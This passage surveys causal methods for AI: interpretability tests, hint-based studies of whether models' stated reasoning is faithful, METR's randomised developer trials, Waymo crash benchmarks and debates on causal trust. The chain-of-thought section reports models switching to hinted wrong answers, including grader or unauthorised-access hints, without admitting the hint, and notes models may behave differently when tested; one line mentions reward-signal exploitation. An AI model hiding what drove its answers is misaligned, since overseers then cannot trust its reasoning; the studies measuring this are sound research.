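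They give the example of a child who can say whether two shapes and two faces have the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, they should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail, the original explanation was too broad. Researchers can test a network the same way by fixing the alignment map on one kind of input and then trying swaps on a new kind, as Sutter and colleagues did with names. A map that has to carry out the algorithm itself will probably fail on the new inputs unless it happens to have learned the general rule.

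Some evidence suggests that explanations of this kind can pass such tests. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables inside a model, and those variables helped predict its answers to altered versions of a task. For instance, if the original task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in another currency.

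The other response is to restrict the map from the start. Allowing only single neurons would be too strict for the adding network, where no neuron holds a + b. The most common choice is to allow only linear maps. One argument for it is that later layers can easily use information stored linearly, so a linear map is more likely to reflect what the network does. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a trained large language model stores non-linearly, but they cite a small network that stores sequences of symbols that way. A restriction to linear maps would miss such variables.

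The restriction is therefore an assumption about the network, much like a missing arrow in a causal graph. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complicated one with a higher score. A researcher can at least report both maps, with each one's score on the trained network and on the same network with random weights. If a map scores 95 percent on the trained network and 94 percent on the random one, the 95 percent is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

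### Stating what a test assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers in the field often report a good test score as if it established a causal claim. For four common methods, they list an assumption that the usual score leaves untested:

| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
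| Activation patching | Patching changes the output | The effect travels along a pathway the model normally uses |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Activating a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's natural units and don't divide further |
| Causal abstraction | High interchange-intervention accuracy | The search for a map found a real match and did not create one |
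| Probing with ablation | Removing the information changes behaviour, or does not | The information is in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

The assumption about patching can fail if the inserted activations switch on a normally dormant pathway. The output would change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the patched component normally controls it.

Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list each assumption with reasons for believing it and a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the evidence that would count against it. The paper would also explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For example, a paper on the well-known GPT-2 circuit for choosing between names such as Mary and John would include among its assumptions that the circuit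 contains every pathway involved.

Their evidence that papers don't already do this is limited. One person examined ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods, and found no section devoted to such assumptions. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found none, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would seldom mention such a section, so this result is weak evidence about the full papers. The coders also judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers offered a test score instead of an argument for identification, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. By the stricter count, this included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of seven on activation patching, where earlier criticism may have made researchers more careful.

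Even a complete list would not show how a researcher chose the variables. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reproducing how researchers labelled their variables will matter more than rerunning their code.

### Guarantees for intervention tests

Interpretability researchers usually run a few thousand interventions and report one average. They may also check the result as they go and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone looks. If θ is the true average and Cₙ is the interval after n tests, a 95 percent confidence sequence satisfies

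P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval for a number of tests n fixed in advance has a margin of √(log(2/0.05)/(2n)). With 1,000 tests, this is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points for the simplest version that lets researchers check the results constantly. A more efficient version takes advantage of low variation in the scores, and in Asiaee's experiments it often needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to reach the same conclusion.

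The researcher first has to define the average by stating which inputs and interventions it covers, and that choice can matter more than the margin of error. Asiaee compressed a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original after swaps. Networks compressed with the best method agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent of the time when that chance was 50 percent, so a claim that the compressed network is "faithful" needs to include the swap rate.

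Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Patching in 3 of the model's 144 attention heads restored about 96 percent of the original behaviour, and patching in 13 restored about 97 percent. Only 110 tests of the smaller circuit and 102 of the larger were needed to establish that the true figure was at least 90 percent. Both circuits therefore pass the same test with a statistical guarantee, but this doesn't show which of them is the mechanism. Asiaee likewise says the method solves the problem of estimation, not identification.

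### Treating an explanation as an estimate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run a huge number of tests without correcting for how many they ran. Interpretability methods can produce similar results. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, whose paper takes its title from the salmon study, gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. A probe could predict from the model's activations, better than chance, whether a review was positive. This was possible because the activations depend on the words in the input, even though a random network has learned nothing about sentiment.

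They recommend testing every finding against networks with random weights, and report that this removes some false discoveries made with probes and makes other effects much smaller. But they consider it a very weak test, because a method can do better on the trained network than on a random one and still leave many possible explanations of the trained network.

Their broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first chooses a set of causal questions about the network, the kinds of explanation to consider, and a measure of error. The error of explanation e is then

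L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If one explanation has a lower error than all the others, it is identifiable, and more tests will eventually pick it out. If several tie for the lowest error, more tests of the same kind will never separate them, and the researcher should report all of them.

The effect of a single component is identifiable in this sense, because anyone can intervene on the component and measure what happens. But if other pathways can produce the same behavior, the claim that the mechanism resides in that component is not identifiable. For the XOR network, a researcher could report how many of the 85 circuits contain each neuron. A neuron that appears in all 85 would be necessary for any of those explanations, while a neuron that appears in only 40 of them would be optional.

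Writing down the questions would also make it easier to see when two studies really disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their inconsistent methods prevented a direct comparison of their results.

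## Testing causal claims about what an AI system does and changes

People who can't see a model's activations can still test causal claims about it. They can change its input and see how the output responds, randomise whether people may use it, or compare its record with that of people doing the same job.

### Does the stated reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text would be useful as a record of what caused the answer. Researchers can test whether it records this accurately by planting a cause, such as a hint that points to a wrong answer, and checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning.

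Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young then ran a larger version with 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, chosen at random.
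3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases, have another language model judge whether the reasoning openly relies on the hint.

The five hints that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or 34 percent. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of those cases, ranging from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also mattered:

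| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% |

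Some answers might have changed by chance, even without a hint. Because Young chose the hinted option at random, the rate at which answers moved to the other wrong options shows how often this happens. If 34 percent of answers moved to the hinted option and 1 percent moved to each of the other wrong options, chance would explain only about 1 of the 34 percentage points.

The acknowledgment rates are less certain. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 70, 74 and 83 percent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the most lenient method and seventh by the strictest. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 percent, almost twice the earlier figure. The reason may be that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed.

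Comparing models is also difficult because each model's rate covers only the questions on which hints changed its answer. One model might follow hints only on questions it can't otherwise answer, while another might follow them even on easy questions. The difference between their rates could then come from the questions rather than from how openly each model reports its reasons.

### Does the stated reasoning cause the answer?

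A hint can affect the answer through the reasoning text even if the text never mentions it:

hint → reasoning → answer, and hint → answer

Suppose a model chooses option B 10 percent of the time without a hint and 60 percent of the time with one. Researchers could take the reasoning it wrote with the hint, delete the hint from the question, and ask the model to finish from there. If it now chose B 50 percent of the time, 40 of the 50 extra percentage points would come through the reasoning. The reasoning would then be a cause of the answer, even though it doesn't mention the hint that shaped it.

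Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found effects of this kind in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that stated reasoning that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a huge computation must leave things out. Letting the models reason at greater length raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90 percent in some settings. They don't claim that stated reasoning is always faithful.

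Other experiments also intervene on the reasoning text, much as interpretability researchers intervene on activations. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different points in its reasoning to find which sentences shift the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they affect what follows. It concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task.

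Researchers have found similar problems without planting artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary questions. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the reverse when the question swaps their names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) changes one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications to find those that affect the decision but don't appear in the reasoning. It also corrects for testing many details.

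How much these failures matter depends on what someone uses the reasoning for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the text is better seen as a scratchpad than as a full account. If a model can't complete a complex task without writing down intermediate steps, a reader may learn a lot from those steps even if they omit some influences. A model can easily use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so hint tests may be weak evidence about its reasoning on complex tasks.

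### Do AI tools speed up software developers?

Developers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and may use it for different tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoids this selection bias with a randomised trial conducted for METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI tools.

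Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
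|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

It is hard to tell how much of the change from a slowdown to a speedup came from better tools, because the mix of developers and tasks may also have changed. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than before, but considers these data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. More developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

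Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20 percent overall. If the developer withholds three of those four from a randomised trial, AI saves only 50 of the remaining 700 minutes, or about 7 percent. The trial can still correctly estimate the saving for the seven submitted tasks, but reweighting them can't recover the saving for all ten unless someone knows how the missing tasks differ.

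Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This is worse, because it biases the comparison even for the submitted tasks. Suppose AI has no effect, and half the tasks take one hour and half take three. With AI allowed, the average is two hours. If developers abandon half of the three-hour tasks when AI is banned, the average for finished tasks in that group falls to 1 hour 40 minutes, and AI appears to slow people down by 20 percent.

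METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. This conclusion assumes that developers know where AI helps most, because they withheld tasks on which they expected large gains. But the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. If developers' expectations are still that unreliable, the withheld tasks may not be the ones with the largest gains.

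A sensitivity analysis can show how much the missing data might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) deliberately assumes large gains for the missing tasks and developers and arrives at a speedup of about 20 percent, which the author does not present as a best guess.

METR is considering several new designs. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent developers from choosing them, though the tasks might not resemble their normal work. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to agree to work without AI.

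Time is also an incomplete measure of productivity. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work, such as how much they tested or documented, differed with and without AI. Some also attempted different kinds of tasks with it. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers have to be observational, because nobody randomly assigns journeys to one or the other. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles to June 2026. That is 82 percent lower than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers.

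The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). To make the human figure comparable, Waymo adjusts for several differences:

- **Vehicles and roads:** The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways.
- **Location:** Busy districts have more crashes, so Waymo reweights local crash rates to match where its cars drive.
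- **Reporting:** Waymo must report every alleged injury, but people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this.
- **Counting:** When two human drivers collide, the benchmark counts two crashed vehicles, because both cars' miles are in the total. Counting one crash would make the human rate look too low.

The reporting adjustment is uncertain because the 32 percent figure is a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. But without the adjustment, the benchmark would still be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than that.

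Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Suppose crashes were three times as common per mile at night, people drove a fifth of their miles at night, and Waymo drove only by day. The benchmark would then be 40 percent too high, and the true reduction would be about 75 percent. If Waymo drove a larger share of its miles at night than human drivers do, as a taxi service might, the comparison would understate the reduction. The E-value for the whole difference is about 10.7, so only an extremely strong hidden confounder could fully account for it.

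Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and they sometimes travel empty, so they have fewer occupants who could be injured. Neither difference seems to explain much of the result. Waymo cites an analysis of insurance claims that found its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were 82 percent less common than the benchmark, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

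The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. This is appropriate for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mix of drivers. A passenger can't use it to judge whether Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver, and Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a comparison with taxis.

Outside researchers reached a similar overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only the reported incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81 percent lower for those with injuries. The analysis still relied on mileage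 that Waymo chose to disclose.

The two analyses differ more city by city. IIHS found a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 percent. IIHS's figure includes minor crashes as well as injury crashes and covers an earlier period, so both could be right. But San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles and, by Waymo's rates, about 59 percent of the injury crashes avoided. If the San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 were too high, Waymo's estimate of the overall reduction would be too high as well.

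Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. For example, a patient could die because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, even if there was no collision. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to the industry in July about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

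### New versions, test conditions and averages

An AI system may be out of date by the time a study of it is finished. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have long had successors. Hint tests are easy to repeat, but they stop being informative if new models ignore the hints. Anthropic reported this problem with Claude Opus 4, which used such hints much less often than earlier models.

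Waymo's total combines data from many software versions. Waymo earlier reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025. Together with the June total, this implies a rate of roughly 0.6 for the miles driven since then, although the mix of cities also changed. A faulty new version could be hard to notice in such data. If an update doubled the injury crash rate from 0.67, Waymo would need about 15 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. To detect a 20 percent increase with the same probability, it would need about 310 million miles, more than it has driven. Waymo relies on simulation and other tests to approve new versions before release.

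Testing can also change the behaviour under study. A question with a planted answer key resembles a test, so a model may treat it differently from a real request. In METR's second trial, the developers changed their behaviour by choosing tasks they were willing to do without AI. Waymo's data come from ordinary journeys, so they are less open to this objection.

These averages don't explain why the effect occurred. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of their setting that might have caused the slowdown, such as the developers' experience with AI and the size of the projects. But they randomised only access to AI, so their evidence about those features is weaker than their evidence for the slowdown.

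Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 96 percent at intersections but only 48 percent for rear-end collisions. Perhaps other drivers run into Waymo's cars through no fault of the software, or perhaps the cars brake in ways that people don't expect. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault. The cause would matter to a city deciding whether to admit the cars, because its drivers might follow more closely than those in Phoenix.

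## Whether causal methods can be a foundation for trust

A city that admits Waymo's cars because of their crash record is relying on a causal claim, namely that replacing human drivers with these cars would reduce injuries. A hospital that adopts a drug because an AI system found a benefit in its records is doing the same. The case for basing such trust on causal methods runs roughly like this:

1. Scientific claims that guide action are about interventions.
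2. Success at prediction does not establish such claims.
3. Causal methods do, by stating assumptions under which the data give the answer.
4. Claims that pass causal tests therefore deserve trust.

*Why Causal Reasoning Is Crucial for Reliable AI Decisions* (2025), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, summarises Christoph Kern and colleagues' defence of the first three steps. They argue that decision-making systems change the outcomes they predict, and that nobody observes the results of decisions not taken, so inferring those results requires explicit causal assumptions. Ernest Fokoué goes further in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI systems' false statements, exploitation of flawed reward signals and failures in new conditions are all causal failures.

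Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, argue that developers need causal methods to balance fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and accuracy. Their follow-up, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, explains why these goals conflict. Each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when something changes, such as a patient's age group or the hospital. A causal graph shows which influences to block. For example, a model that predicts readmission might let age affect its predictions through laboratory results but not through type of insurance. In a simulation of this case, the method that used the graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but the researchers had generated the data from that same graph. They also concede that ordinary statistics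 may be enough for a single goal and a limited set of changes.

These authors write about AI systems in general, so applying their arguments to scientific claims is a further step.

### Claims that people trust for other reasons

Mathematicians trust a theorem because it has a proof, whether a person or an AI system found it. King contrasts this with the empirical sciences. Biologists use AlphaFold's database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures because its predictions have often matched measured structures. People likewise trust weather forecasts because of their record.

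Forecasts also guide action. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on prediction alone for the weather, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. The decision also depends on the causal claim that umbrellas keep people dry, but the forecast doesn't have to supply that claim.

A drug developer who uses a predicted protein structure to design a molecule also needs to know whether blocking that protein would help patients, and the accuracy of the structure is no evidence that it would. The first step of the argument is therefore right about claims about what an action would do, but much AI-based science makes no such claims and doesn't need causal methods to be trusted.

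### What an agent must have learned to cope with change

The causal hierarchy theorem supports the second step, because models that predict observational data equally well can disagree about interventions. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a simulated example in which models predicted lung cancer from smoking and diet, with or without lung volume, a collider. Including lung volume slightly improved predictions in a second observational study but worsened them in a randomised trial.

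*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. If an agent makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions, and the barometer can show how. Suppose an agent has to say each day whether there will be a storm, without seeing any instruments. We tell it that someone will push the needle down every day and will also force a storm on a share r of days. (The interventions don't have to be practical.) The probability of a storm is then

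r + 0.24(1 − r)

A perfect agent predicts a storm only when the overall chance of one exceeds 0.5, so it changes its answer at r = 0.34. From that switching point, anyone can work out that the chance of a storm when someone pushes the needle down is 0.24. Pushing the needle up gives the same switching point, so the needle has no effect on the storm. An agent that mistook the needle for a cause would put the chance of a storm at 0.8 or more whenever the needle was down, and would predict a storm for every value of r.

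The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every intervention of this kind on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe, and with every random mixture of these interventions.
- It knows which change has occurred. An agent that had to work this out for itself would need at least as much causal knowledge.
- The full set of variables includes all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.
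- The best decision depends on the environment, and the environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as with the umbrella. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do.

If the agent's decisions are only close to the best possible, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak arrows.

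The theorem is compatible with the second step because it requires success under interventions. A high score on more records of needles and storms would not meet that requirement. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn to adapt to interventions if its training data don't identify the causal model. To find out whether an agent can adapt, someone would have to test it under many interventions, and those tests would themselves be experiments.

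A later theorem covers agents that pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made up of as many as n steps. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its decisions reveal the probability P of any immediate result of an action to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

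With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error is at most about 5 percentage points. This model need not specify which of two simultaneous variables affects the other, so achieving new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. By this reasoning, an AI system that reliably completes long and varied experiments in one laboratory has probably learned what its actions do there, but it may still fail in a laboratory that works differently.

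### Fokoué's necessity theorem

Fokoué offers his own theorem, which he says shows that any algorithm with guaranteed performance in new environments must implicitly encode causal structure. The theorem divides the features a model could use into "causally invariant" and "spurious". A model that uses spurious features will do badly in some environment, while the best model that uses only causally invariant features will do equally well in all of them.

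The proof requires every non-causal feature to change its relation to the outcome in some environment. Fokoué justifies this by saying that a feature whose relation never changed would be "invariant and hence causal", but a feature can be invariant without being a cause. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom of the cancer differs between the populations, but another may not, so the second could reliably predict cancer in both without causing it.

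A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let X be a cause of Y, and S a symptom of Y:

- Y = X + noise
- S = Y + noise

If X and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the average squared errors in predicting Y are:

| Features used | Symptom behaves as in training | Symptom reversed (S = −Y + noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 1 |
| Cause and symptom | 0.5 | 3.5 |

If the symptom's relation to the outcome never reverses, the model that uses the symptom is better everywhere. This contradicts the theorem if "causal" means "a cause of the outcome". If "causal" means "invariant", the theorem means only that a model will work everywhere if it uses relations that hold everywhere. That is true, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone intervened on those features.

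Fokoué's first simulation has the same problem. The feature that Fokoué calls causal equals U plus noise, and the outcome equals 2U + Z plus noise, where U and Z are background variables. The feature predicts the outcome because both depend on U, but it does not appear in the equation for the outcome, so setting it from outside would not change the outcome. The simulation does show the danger of unstable features. When the spurious feature's relation to the outcome reversed, the error of a model that used it rose to about 18 times its training level, while the error of the adjusted model hardly changed.

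Binkyte and colleagues (2026) warn that if every training environment has the same confounding, a method that looks for stable relations may select one that is spurious.

### Do causes predict better in new places?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only the causes of an outcome predict it better in new settings. They used 16 tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes and hospital readmission. For each task, they selected the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, trained models on some groups or places, and tested them on others. In all 16, models that used every available feature were more accurate in the new setting than models that used only causes. For diabetes, the causes included education and past smoking, while the full set also included health insurance, which people with diabetes have more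 reason to buy.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the data did not meet the theory's conditions. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many supposed causes had unstable relations to the outcome, which suggests hidden confounders or wrong labels, while many other features were stable. In their simulation, using all features worked better when the relations held, and using only the cause worked better when the other features' relations to the outcome reversed. Nastl and Hardt likewise say that their own results don't contradict the theory, but they think its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data.

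Kostin and colleagues show when causal knowledge can help an analyst who also has a few labelled cases from the new setting. Suppose the causal graph leaves K candidate models and the analyst has n labelled cases. The analyst can reliably exploit the best candidate only if its error is lower than the others' by at least roughly log(K)/n. In linear models, a larger change between settings produces larger differences in error, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different.

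These results count against the claim that causal models are generally more robust, but not against the second step of the argument. An analyst can use insurance records to estimate how many people in a new region have diabetes, but cancelling someone's insurance will not prevent the disease.

### Where the causal knowledge comes from

The third step is that causal methods establish claims about interventions by stating assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized the main objection in 1989 as "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that a causal conclusion needs causal premises. The causal hierarchy theorem later made a version of this precise. The methods are still useful. In the hospital example, knowing that severity affected both prescribing and recovery made it possible to calculate the drug's effect, which nobody had known. But the methods need some causal knowledge to produce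 more, so they can't be the source of all of it.

The objection also applies to causal discovery. An algorithm can draw a causal arrow that nobody specified, but it still relies on causal premises such as faithfulness, even if these aren't about particular variables such as fertiliser or rainfall. Carnegie Mellon University, where Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed their methods, says only that algorithms can sometimes recover causal structure under plausible assumptions.

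In *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?*, Freedman and Humphreys (1999) called claims to a rigorous method "premature at best", even after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had replied to their earlier criticism. They argued that the theorems do not cover samples of realistic size and that the published examples suggest that the algorithms fail. Later work, including the proof by Robins and colleagues, among them Spirtes and Scheines, supports the objection about sample size. The record on examples is now mixed, since algorithms have recovered strong effects in physical systems with known causes and missed others. This supports the modest claim that algorithms sometimes find causes, but relying on a particular arrow in a causal graph requires more evidence.

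Some people would respond that only experiments reveal causes. In *Causal Discovery by Computer*, Glymour (2015) imagines the statistician R. A. Fisher saying this to someone who is evidently Isaac Newton, who replies that it would rule out his explanation of the planets' motions. The reply is fair, but Newton's theory also made precise numerical predictions, which are a much harder test than a pattern of independencies.

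Experiments need assumptions too. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt gives an example in which different causal structures remain possible after every experiment, and concludes that trials are not a gold standard on their own. Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton argued in 2018 that randomisation balances two groups only on average over many repetitions, so any one trial may be unbalanced. Randomisation also doesn't prevent differences that arise afterwards, as when developers in METR's study abandoned tasks because they couldn't use AI on them.

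The statistician Philip Dawid has questioned what the arrows in a causal graph mean. If a graph only summarizes independencies, X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y have the same content, and neither predicts the effect of an action. Reading an arrow as a prediction about an intervention requires an extra assumption and a clear idea of what the intervention is. Total cholesterol, for example, combines several kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of lowering it depends on which kind falls. A graph with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease might fit the data perfectly and still not determine what lowering total cholesterol would do. Researchers who explain neural networks must also choose variables, and many different choices can pass their tests.

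None of this refutes the third step if we take it to mean only that the claim follows from the assumptions. But the fourth step requires the assumptions to be true.

### How credible five assumptions are together

Suppose a study's conclusion depends on five assumptions, such as no hidden confounders, accurate outcome labels and no biased selection of patients. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is

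0.9⁵ = 0.59

If the assumptions are not independent, the probability that they all hold could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 percent, if they always fail together. A reader who found every assumption plausible could therefore still have weak grounds for trusting the result. These figures differ from the probability that the conclusion is true, because the drug might work even if the study was flawed, and a slight failure of an assumption may hardly change the estimate.

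Analysts can also choose the assumptions that give the result they want, and AI agents make this cheap. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both had to make defensible choices, and both succeeded:

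| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the second interval contains the first estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect an association that small, so it did not show that there was none. But someone who read only one agent's conclusion would have been misled about how firmly the data supported it.

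Defenders of causal methods can reply that stating an assumption at least lets others challenge it. A hospital that acts on an unexplained prediction also assumes that nothing important is confounded, but nobody has written that assumption down, so it is unlikely to be checked.

Some assumptions also have consequences that researchers can test. Suppose a true assumption passes its test 95 percent of the time and a false one passes 30 percent of the time. If an assumption has a 90 percent chance of being true before the test, passing raises that chance to about 97 percent. If all five assumptions passed such tests, the chance that all were true would rise from 59 to 84 percent. But the most important assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, are often the hardest to test.

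A third reply is that researchers can use several designs whose weaknesses are unrelated, which epidemiologists call triangulation. In the hospital examples, adjusting for severity, sending letters to doctors at random and comparing changes at two hospitals gave estimated benefits of 10, 10 and 5 percentage points. The main risk was hidden frailty for the first design, letters that changed other aspects of care for the second, and diverging trends for the third. The estimates need not match in size, because the designs measure effects on different groups of patients, but it would be quite a coincidence if three unrelated errors all biased the estimates in the same direction.

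To see how much agreement can add, suppose that benefit and harm are initially equally likely and that each design has a 59 percent chance of being sound. An unsound design gets the direction right half the time by luck, so a single design is right 80 percent of the time. If two designs agree and their flaws are unrelated, the probability that they are right is 94 percent. If they have the same flaw, it stays at 80 percent. For instance, all three hospital designs would be wrong together if a language model had labelled the recoveries and tended to overrate the recovery of patients who took the drug. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same records are even less independent.

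### Causal methods as one kind of evidence

Triangulation still relies mostly on statistical comparisons. In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a broader view, now known as evidential pluralism. They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A difference between patients may come from confounding, but knowledge of the mechanism makes that explanation less likely. A real mechanism may also make no overall difference, as when exercise increases appetite but burns the extra calories, leaving weight unchanged.

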